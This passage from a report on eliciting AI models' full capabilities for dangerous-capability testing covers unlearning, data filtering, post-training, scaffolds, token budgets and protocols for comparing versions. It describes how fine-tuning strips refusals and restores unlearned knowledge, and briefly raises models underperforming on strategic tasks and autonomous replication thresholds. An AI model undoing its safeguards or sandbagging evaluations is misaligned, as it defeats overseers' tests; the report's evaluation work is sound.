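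*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found, in two model families and with three unlearning methods, that adjusting a model's internal states could recover forgotten material without retraining. It concluded that unlearning may suppress knowledge more than it removes it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which retraining on harmless data unrelated to the forgotten subject restored lost answers. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests a reason. In simple networks whose weights researchers can read directly, training on unrelated material mostly moved the weights back along the path they had taken during unlearning.

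Leaving the material out of pretraining works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tests.

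O'Brien and colleagues then compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. The two protections performed about equally well on ordinary test questions, but they differed under further training. Circuit breaking rapidly lost its effect, even when the new training text consisted of harmless encyclopedia articles. The filtered models' protection lasted through 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards could withstand. Two models with similar default scores on a dangerous subject can therefore have very different elicitable capabilities if only one of them originally learned the subject.

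Filtering also has limits. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered ones, and none of the protections they tried still worked after fine-tuning combined with supplied text. Filtering therefore supports claims about what a model knows much better than claims about what it can do with a search engine, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information by searching may not need the model. Their models are also small by current standards, and they measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

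### Can post-training add capability?

Developers' results since 2023 show that evaluators can't safely skip testing an update just because it leaves the base model unchanged. Skipping such updates would make sense if fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities, as Jain and colleagues concluded. Narayanan and Kapoor relied on a similar view when they defended GPT-4 in 2023.

DeepSeek built R1-Zero on its existing base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used no fine-tuning on human-written examples. For each question, the training program collected 16 attempts, checked the final answers by fixed rules and adjusted the weights to make the attempts that passed more likely. On AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, the share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Combining 16 answers to each problem raised the share to 86.7%.

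Researchers dispute whether this is new ability or better use of old ability. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, scoring both by pass@k, where k is the number of attempts allowed. With one attempt, the trained versions scored higher, in one case by nearly 30 points. As k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one science and mathematics test, the base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that training had mainly made it more frequent and somewhat less varied.

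In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let a base model write the solution, and used signals from its trained counterpart to decide when to nudge the base model's internal states towards a particular step, such as checking a result. For models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the trained model's improvement in mathematics, although it steered only around 5–12% of the tokens. It recovered only 11% for models trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have taught these models when to use methods they already had, while distillation seems to have added new ones.

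This dispute matters less for an inability claim than it might seem, because C(v) depends on a budget. Suppose a base model solves a task once in 100,000 attempts. A team limited to 1,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing a solution. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to one in five, ten attempts will usually be enough. For any realistic attacker, C(v) has gone from almost nothing to something usable, even if the ability was arguably there all along. Similarly, the nudged base models in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment needed the trained model as a guide, which nobody has before the update exists.

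Training can also teach a model to solve problems that the original fails even after repeated attempts. This is difficult because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. In the common method that DeepSeek used, the training signal for attempt i is its advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε), where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these scores over a group of attempts at the same problem, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

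Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way round this for five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each of three rounds, they identified problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and resumed reinforcement learning. On three sets of mathematics problems, the models' average pass@256 ended up 9.8 points above that of their starting versions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain includes the teacher's help, but a developer preparing an update is free to use such help.

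Other experiments suggest the limits of reinforcement learning. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model trained with easier versions of a task mixed in learned to solve a harder version that its base model could not. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on basic skills transferred only weakly when the harder task required an operation the model had never practised. Qu's account fits both results. Reinforcement learning can strengthen solutions that a model already produces occasionally, and it can sometimes combine skills the model has separately. If the model lacks a necessary skill, it usually has to get it from other training.

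Commercial developers now use post-training for much of a model's improvement. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It calls the later version a substantial improvement in intelligence, and credits more training, harder reinforcement learning environments and new learning methods. This is a developer's description of its own product, and the base was not strictly frozen. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining of Composer 2 before its reinforcement learning. Even so, an evaluator who skipped testing because both versions started from the same published weights would have missed the improvement.

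### Don't default scores and capability go together?

Across models, default performance and elicitable capability usually rise together. In Bowen and colleagues' data, the Llama models that scored higher on a common-sense test also did better on hazardous chemistry, and models that do well with plain prompts tend to do well with good ones. Evaluators can therefore learn something from quick tests of default behaviour.

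Default scores are useful as a screen. If the new version suddenly does much better on ordinary biology or programming questions, the evaluator should prioritise it for elicitation. A screen can also help divide a limited budget among many updates. Multiple-choice questions that models don't refuse work better for this than plain dangerous requests, where refusals hide differences in capability.

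A claim about the worst case needs more than a correlation. Suppose that C varies across models with a standard deviation of 20 points and has a correlation of 0.9 with the default score. Predictions from the default score would still typically be off by 20 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 8.7 points. If the prediction for a new version is 10 points below the capability threshold T, and the errors follow a bell curve, the true value exceeds T about one time in eight. That risk is too high when the capability is helping someone make a biological weapon. These numbers are invented, but the same formula gives some prediction error for any correlation short of perfect.

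The correlation also may not hold for the next update. Refusal training deliberately changes default answers to dangerous questions but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so it breaks the correlation on the very questions that a claim of inability depends on. Further training can also reverse the ranking of two models. Qu cites experiments by Kang and colleagues in which checkpoints with higher accuracy before reinforcement learning ended up weaker than the others after identical training. An evaluator who used the earlier scores to choose which checkpoint to examine closely would have picked the wrong one.

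## How much does elicitation add, and does the gain carry over to the next version?

In studies since 2023, elicitation has raised scores by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 40. The gain varies with the task, the version and how much effort the starting score already includes, so an evaluator cannot measure it once and add the same amount to each new version's default score.

### Converting gains into training compute

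The early estimates concern systems that are now obsolete, but the unit introduced with them, the compute-equivalent gain, is still useful. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding and choosing among several solutions. The techniques improved scores on different tests, so the researchers could not compare them directly. Instead, they calculated how many times more computing power a developer would have needed in training for the same improvement.

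Suppose a technique raises the score of a model trained with computing power X. If a model trained with X′ would reach the same score without the technique, the compute-equivalent gain is X′/X. For example, if each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on a test, a technique that adds 7 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.7, or about five.

Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques they reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The techniques were cheap to develop, since fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

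These figures come from published results, not new experiments, and the conversion to compute depends on the test. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points in the example above, the same 7-point improvement would be worth 10^1.4, or about 25 times the compute. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the technique is powerful or that extra training compute hardly helps on that test. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a 2024 follow-up, used the same unit to forecast later gains, with a warning that much of the forecast was guesswork.

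### What METR could add to GPT-4

METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, directly measured the gain from elicitation on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions with a web browser. It first ran the GPT-4 base model and the March and June 2023 releases that Chen and colleagues compared, all in the same simple scaffold. It then added tools and better prompts to the June version's scaffold. In the most elaborate set-up, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

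The base model completed about 5% of the tasks and the June release about 30%. OpenAI's post-training added about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements raised the score from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it for this kind of work.

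Both numbers could be off. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which probably exaggerates the effect of post-training. The 8 points may be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited service and didn't test dangerous tasks. Developers may have left more room for improvement on those. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so putting software around a model can lower its score.

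### Larger budgets

METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its agents had stopped improving. Evaluators now see gains at far larger budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software engineering tests. On tests of mathematics and academic knowledge, a budget of up to 5 million tokens raised performance by about 22%.

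AISI also built two simulated networks for testing cyberattacks, one of which requires 32 steps to take over. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. METR's tentative conclusion doesn't hold for long tasks like these, where a user can get much more out of an already well-trained model by paying for more or longer attempts.

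In its work on cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate. If b is the number of tokens, the score is approximately

S(b) = a + k log₂ b,

where a is a constant and k is the gain per doubling. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so if it adds 10 points, the next 10 points cost ten times as much again. Testers are likely to run out of money before they find a model's limit. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since no score can pass 100%.

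The gain per doubling also depends on the task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, all the models levelled off within the standard budget on HealthBench, a test of medical tasks. Extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack.

Newer models also gain more than older ones from the same increase in tokens, which matters most for comparing versions. Suppose two versions both score 40% with 1 million tokens, and each doubling adds 3 points to the old version's score and 6 to the new one's. After six doublings, at 64 million tokens, they score 58% and 76%. Testing only at 1 million tokens would miss this gap, and adding the old version's 18-point gain to the new version's starting score would underestimate its final score by 18 points.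 Starting scores can also differ between models. In AISI's simulated attack, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

### One test, two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into small abstract games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, with two scaffolds. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

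| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising effort from medium to maximum adds 24.1 points with the Standard harness. With the adapter it adds only 0.2, because the model already solves nearly everything at medium effort. The adapter also costs less at every effort level, so for a tester on a tight budget, the only reason to use the Standard harness would be to treat all models alike.

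Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% to the harness. That is a fair warning to anyone comparing the score with another model's Standard score. But it is misleading about capability, because nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter contains knowledge of the games. The adapter keeps the model's own working available, much as Claude Code did before the March 2026 bug started discarding it. Constantin also notes that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

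In November, OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard set-up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it reached 100% with a provider adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic's model therefore leads by 8.7 points on the standard set-up, but OpenAI's leads by 21 points if each model is judged by the highest of these scores.

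Neither the 8.7-point gap nor the 21-point gap measures the difference in elicitable capability. The first comes from a set-up in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost 30 points below its best, and which may have lowered Fable 5.2's score too. The second is between a score from a tailored set-up and one from a general set-up. Fable 5.2 can't be ahead in elicitable capability on this test, because GPT-6.2 Astra's best score is 100%, the maximum. An adapter suited to Anthropic's models could bring Fable 5.2 level.

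### Scaffolds written by stronger models

Testers can now give some of the work of elicitation to another AI model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks came from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Each strong model received instructions, code for calling the weaker model, and 195 questions with answers. It could test and revise its scaffold on these any number of times, although the instructions discouraged wasteful testing. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on all 3,900 questions. They did this 72 times, three times for each combination of models and software.

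In 57 of the runs, the weaker model was GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 48.8% with a plain prompt. Every scaffold raised that score, to an average of 76.3% and a high of 91.2% with a scaffold by GPT-5.5. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, so on these tests a good scaffold raised the score more than moving to the larger model did. A scaffold designed by people scored higher still, at 93.9%.

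Scores depended heavily on the ability of the model that wrote the scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.1% with scaffolds it wrote for itself and 87.5% with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7's scaffolds improved from 71.1% at low reasoning effort to 85.6% at the highest setting. Testing more often on the 195 questions made almost no difference.

All 57 scaffolds forced answers into the required format, and nearly all sorted questions by type and handled each type separately. These measures prevent careless errors, but they can't explain why some scaffolds beat others, because almost all the scaffolds used them. The better scaffolds tended to have special handling for reversed questions ("least likely" instead of "most likely") and to extract the story's facts before answering. Telling the model to reason step by step made less than a point of difference. These are correlations,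 since the builders chose their own techniques and usually combined several.

The best scaffolds also left little for the weaker model to do. Many questions followed regular patterns, and the builders wrote ordinary programs that answered them by rule. In the run that scored 91.2%, code and rules answered 86% of the questions. In a run by Opus 4.7 that scored 87.9%, they answered all of them. Any model inside that last scaffold would have gotten the same score, so the score can't measure GPT-5.4-mini's ability.

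Finding such patterns is a legitimate skill, as Qian and colleagues argue, but it is the scaffold builder's skill, not the model's. Their suggestion that scaffolds mainly recover ability the weaker model already has does not fit runs in which that model answered few or none of the questions. Two versions tested with this kind of scaffold get nearly the same score, however different they are, which makes them hard to compare.

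Five of the builders also wrote scaffolds for a stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash. The table gives average accuracy on each test for these builders.

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini, plain | GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold | Gemini-3.5-flash, plain | Gemini-3.5-flash, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50% | 89% | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 57% | 73% | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 41% | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 47% | 71% | 98% | 96% |

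The scaffolds improved GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on every test. Almost all of Gemini's improvement came from BigToM, the test that programs could solve most easily, and on two tests the scaffolds made Gemini slightly worse on average. Across the 20 combinations of builder and test, Gemini lost accuracy in 9 and GPT-5.4-mini in none. The overall gap between the two models shrank from 27 points with plain prompts to 12 with scaffolds.

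Qian and colleagues found that a model gained more on a test where it had started out lower, with a correlation of 0.75. This is partly because a model that starts at 98% can gain at most 2 points. The losses are more informative, since they show that extra instructions and rules can make a good model fail questions it would otherwise have got right.

The builders wrote separate scaffolds for Gemini, so the experiment did not test moving a finished scaffold from one model to another. If anything, the results make such a move look riskier, because even scaffolds built for Gemini lowered some of its scores.

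### Why a recipe may fit the next version badly

Testers who have spent weeks finding a good recipe for one version will naturally try it on the next. What they learn depends on how well it suits each version. Write G(v, e) = C(v) − S(v, e) for the elicitation gap that recipe e leaves on version v. Then, for any single recipe,

C(new) − C(old) = [S(new, e) − S(old, e)] + [G(new, e) − G(old, e)].

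The first bracket is the difference the testers observe. It equals the real change in capability only if the recipe leaves the same gap on both versions. A recipe tuned on the old version often leaves a larger gap on the new one, so the observed difference tends to understate the improvement.

The error can also go the other way, as with the two Astra versions. With ARC Prize's standard set-up, the score rose by 7.6 points between September and November. If the best adapter scores stand in for C, the gap was 37.2 points for the old version and 29.7 for the new one. The formula gives 7.6 + 29.7 − 37.2 = 0.1, the difference between adapter scores of 99.9% and 100%. The new version had become better at working with a set-up that suited neither version, which is a real improvement for anyone who has to use it. But the old version's adapter score was already so close to 100% that the test could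 not show whether elicitable capability had grown.

An elicitation recipe can work less well on a new version for several reasons. The new version may respond differently to a familiar phrase, as GPT-4 did to "think step by step", or make mistakes with a tool format that its predecessor handled well. The recipe may include corrections for errors the new version no longer makes, which then become a distraction. The old token budget may also be too small, because the new version can make use of ten times as many tokens.

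In 2024, METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. A small amount of work on the scaffold produced substantial gains, but many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when time ran out, so METR declined to give an upper limit for the model's capabilities. If it had stopped after the first attempt, it would have recorded the scaffold's poor fit as a weakness of the model.

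### Growth in what is known about a fixed version

K(v, t) is the highest score that any tester has obtained from version v by date t. It is a lower bound on C(v), and it cannot fall while the version is unchanged.

In 2024, Anthropic's teams informally estimated how fast K might rise for a version they were testing, given three more months of improved elicitation and no further pretraining. They estimated the chances that the version would cross Anthropic's warning lines, which were test results that would oblige the company to strengthen its safeguards or design harder tests. They put the chance of crossing the line for autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, at roughly 30%. The chance of crossing at least one line for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons was also 30%, and for cyberattacks it was 5%.

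If those three events were independent, the chance of crossing at least one line would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 53%. They probably weren't, since one good technique could help with all three, so the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. One contributor later explained that part of the uncertainty was about which warning lines Anthropic would set for the next round, and cautioned against reading much confidence into the 30%. The estimate was still striking because the model's weights would not change.

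Anthropic also kept a safety buffer, equivalent to about a sixfold increase in effective compute, before capabilities it considered actually dangerous. Davidson and colleagues found gains large enough for one good technique to use up this buffer, but that comparison is too pessimistic because they measured gains over models without the technique, and Anthropic's testers were already using many of the standard ones.

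New models speed up this growth. Qian and colleagues' results imply that each stronger model can be used to get more out of older ones, at least on tasks with regular patterns. Falling prices also speed it up. If the price of tokens falls to a tenth, an attacker with a fixed budget can buy ten times as many, and C(v) rises because the attacker can now afford recipes that were too expensive before.

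### Tests that run out of room

Elicitation can reveal a difference between versions only if the test still has tasks that they fail. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the set of tasks was nearly saturated by March 2026.

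The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the historical trend as a doubling every four months. At that rate, a 12-fold increase takes more than a year, so two versions released a few months apart could easily have overlapping intervals even if the newer one were much more capable.

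When AISI measures time horizons, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. Without the token limit, the models it tests succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. AISI accepts that the results understate what models can do with more tokens and better scaffolds, because this method lets it compare models. That is a sensible way to follow a trend, but not to support a claim that a model can't do something.

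In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's tests of abilities that could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They describe these abilities as growing quickly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR responded by adding harder tasks, including much longer ones and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

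Models are less likely to reach the maximum score on open-ended tasks, but their best performance is also harder to elicit. There is no quick way to check whether a proposed evaluation would be useful to METR, for example, so repeated attempts and larger budgets probably add much less than they do in programming. A low score on such a task could mean that the model lacks judgement or that testers had no easy way to elicit it.

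## How should elicitation be repeated on the updated model, and how is the result read?

Between two tests, the developer changes the model, and the testers usually get better at getting good work out of models. To separate the effects of these two changes, testers can run both versions with both the old elicitation recipe and a new one. The UK's AI Security Institute, METR and NAAIMES have published advice that covers most of the steps, though mainly for testing a single model. METR called its 2024 guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

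### Fixing the task, the attacker and the threshold

The testers start by writing down the harmful task, the people who might attempt it and the capability threshold. The AI Security Institute says that malicious actors differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. These differences determine which recipes the testers have to try. A lone beginner with a chat subscription can reword prompts and retry, while a well-funded group can fine-tune any model whose weights are public. Under Microsoft's safety framework, testers are also expected to allow for the resources of the attackers in each scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 75% on this point and called for more detail about those resources.

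Testers should settle the threshold before anyone sees a score. Otherwise a developer could judge the new version by an easier standard than the old one. In 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make them. METR (2025), which reviewed the method, asked what results would place a model in OpenAI's "High" capability category. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process and has internal thresholds that it registered in advance, but it did not share them. For companies whose thresholds must change as tests change, METR suggested a compromise in which they show each new set of thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before the evaluation begins.

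Next the testers divide the tasks. NAAIMES recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for getting to know the model's behaviour, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning the recipe (the development tasks), and 20–30% for the final score (the held-out tasks). At those proportions, 100 held-out tasks would require 330 to 500 tasks in total. That is a lot if an expert has to write each one, but NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

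### Getting access to both versions

For dangerous tasks, the testers need a helpful-only version of each model. If they can remove refusals only from the new one, part of any rise in the score will come from the missing refusals.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort outside testers' access into levels. With black-box access, testers can send prompts and read the answers, in some cases from a helpful-only version. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets testers inspect the model's internal workings and fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update. However, an update that looks minor can add a lot of capability, and testers who can't fine-tune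 the new version may miss it.

The time testers get with the new version matters as much as their access to it. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers sometimes get more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A short deadline biases a comparison of versions because the old recipe may have taken months to develop, and a recipe that testers put together in four days will probably leave a larger elicitation gap on the new version.

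The old version also has to remain available. Charnock and colleagues ask developers to give outside testers lasting access to models that newer ones have replaced, so that others can repeat earlier tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat tests on the 2023 versions of GPT-4.

### Running the old recipe on both versions

Before testing the new version, testers rerun the old recipe on the old version. The result should match the original score, allowing for chance. If a version that once solved 31 tasks out of 100 now solves 18, something other than the model has probably changed. METR recommends a similar check, in which testers apply their whole procedure to a reference model and see whether it scores about as expected. NAAIMES lists possible causes of a mismatch, including heavier quantisation, bugs in the software that runs the model and errors in how that software formats prompts.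 It advises testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of their own code and every setting, because they may be unable to reproduce the earlier run without them.

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. METR reports that an early version of ProtocolQA, a test of spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, overestimated models' performance. OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models, which kept the scores comparable.

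The testers then run the old recipe on the new version, along with ordinary prompts. This takes little effort and sometimes gives a clear answer. If the new version clearly passes the threshold with the unadapted recipe, the inability claim is false. A similar or lower score is much harder to interpret. According to METR, a model should not be noticeably worse than earlier generations at basic skills such as following instructions, using its tools in the right format and making a reasonable attempt at the goal. If an update seems to have weakened these skills, testers should suspect the recipe before they conclude that the model has lost an ability.

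### Tuning a new recipe

To adapt the recipe, the testers read the records of the new version's failures on the development tasks. METR sorts failures by how easily more elicitation could fix them:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a little training or work on the scaffold removes them on almost any task. The model refuses, waits for a person to approve a step, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unspent.
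- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, for example.
- Trade-offs are failures that testers can correct on one kind of task at the risk of causing others elsewhere. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but an instruction to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

METR's main test for a spurious failure is whether an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it. The failure should also recur in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard a task is.

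Testers fix the most important causes of failure, run the development tasks again and repeat. Some fixes will remove parts of the old recipe. Suppose the old version gave up too early, so the recipe includes an instruction never to abandon an approach. A new version that follows instructions more closely might spend its whole budget on a hopeless idea.

NAAIMES asks testers to document each change, the reason for it and its effect. Researchers at the AI Security Institute also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. But some failed techniques are worth retrying after an update, because a phrase that had no effect on one version may help the next, as "think step by step" did with GPT-3.5.

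### Scoring the recipe, then trying it on the old version

When tuning ends, the testers run the finished recipe once on the held-out tasks. NAAIMES calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. For example, suppose 20 recipes each have a true success rate of 40%, and testers try each on its own set of 100 tasks. The best score will average about 49% through luck alone. If the testers used the same 100 tasks for every recipe, the scores would be correlated and the overestimate would be smaller.

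METR allows testers to correct spurious failures even at this stage, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. This makes sense when the aim is to avoid underestimating a model, but a comparison also requires applying the same rule to both versions. If testers excuse the new version's refusals and formatting errors but not the old version's, they will create a difference that the update did not cause.

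Testers also need to look for false successes. When OpenAI let gpt-oss browse the web during hacking exercises, it blocked sites that held published solutions and almost any page that contained an exercise's name or answer. A far higher score on the development tasks than on the held-out ones suggests that the recipe fits the development tasks too closely. METR suggests trying a less specialised recipe to find out whether the specialisation is lowering the final score.

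Grading can also favour one version. Testers often have a language model mark the answers, and these judges tend to give long or confident answers higher marks. An update that changes only the style of the answers could therefore change the score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that a judge that agrees well with human markers can still produce a convincing but false difference in scores. Testers can have people mark a sample of the answers, then use those marks to estimate and correct the judge's bias.

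Finally, the testers run the new recipe on the old version, with the same tasks, token budget and scoring. This run matters even though the old version is being replaced, because without it the testers can't tell whether a higher score for the new version comes from the update, from their own progress in elicitation, or from both.

If the testers study failures on the held-out tasks to prepare for the next update, those tasks become development tasks. The next comparison will need new held-out tasks, which both versions must attempt.

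### When to stop and what to report

Testers can always try another elicitation recipe, so they need to set a stopping rule in advance. Under METR's guidelines, they can stop tuning once they have dealt with all spurious failures and have either addressed every major type of failure or fixed the five most important causes and found that new types are appearing.

This rule has the advantage of depending on the failures, not the score. A team that stopped as soon as the new version matched the old one would always report no change, and one that stopped whenever the score came close to the threshold would always report a model below it.

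METR also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team, trying 100 strategies, might find one that works. The declaration is weak evidence by itself, but a second team can later check it by trying to beat the score, and the testers can compare their predictions with what people eventually get from the model.

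The final report should give each version's budget, including the number of attempts, the tokens per attempt, the staff time and skills, the computing power for any fine-tuning and the techniques that failed. If the old recipe took six weeks to develop and the new one took five days, readers should expect further work to raise the new version's score. Testers have no settled standard to follow. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, asked for comments on draft guidance until March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

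### When testers need to fine-tune

Fine-tuning is often the most expensive part of the procedure, and many outside testers have no access to it. They need it most when attackers could fine-tune the model themselves. Attackers can do this with any model whose weights are public, and they may be able to if the weights could be stolen or the developer sells a fine-tuning service.

For a model that stays on the developer's servers, Redwood Research describes when prompting a helpful-only version might be enough. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform, then argues that helpful-only training removes most of them. A general reluctance to discuss dangerous subjects would probably show up throughout that training, so the training would remove it. Underperformance on only a few strategically important tasks could survive, so the developer would have to show that it is unlikely or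 fine-tune the model on that kind of task. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations can still understate what the model can do, because the model may do better with methods that no person would use.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how much fine-tuning can add to a model's capability and how much the gain varies by subject. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed attackers who understood machine learning, could collect specialised data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then continued its reinforcement learning on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises.

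On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the expert level of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had added training data for that skill.

On the hardest hacking exercises, fine-tuning added so little that the difference could have been chance. The original model had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser rarely helped either, because the fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts. Most of the failures the researchers saw were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these skills. Other methods, including training on successful examples and choosing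 among several proposed actions, added no more than four points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. Testers who already had a helpful-only version and good tools might therefore have seen much of the gain without any training on biology. For an ordinary update, this suggests starting with those two measures, then fine-tuning on specific tasks if the score comes near the threshold or the weights will be public. This lesson is tentative because it comes from one model. The hacking result may also be partly due to the researchers' simple scaffolds and to their training data, which they describe as small and incomplete.

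OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded from these tests that the model did not reach High capability in either area. METR's review gives some outside support for the method. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed the six most urgent. However, OpenAI limited METR to proposals that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities. METR's nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI approval over the published review.

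*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, reported that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions of its models trained for specific dangerous tasks, and that it was unclear from the company's public reports whether it was doing so.

### A constructed example

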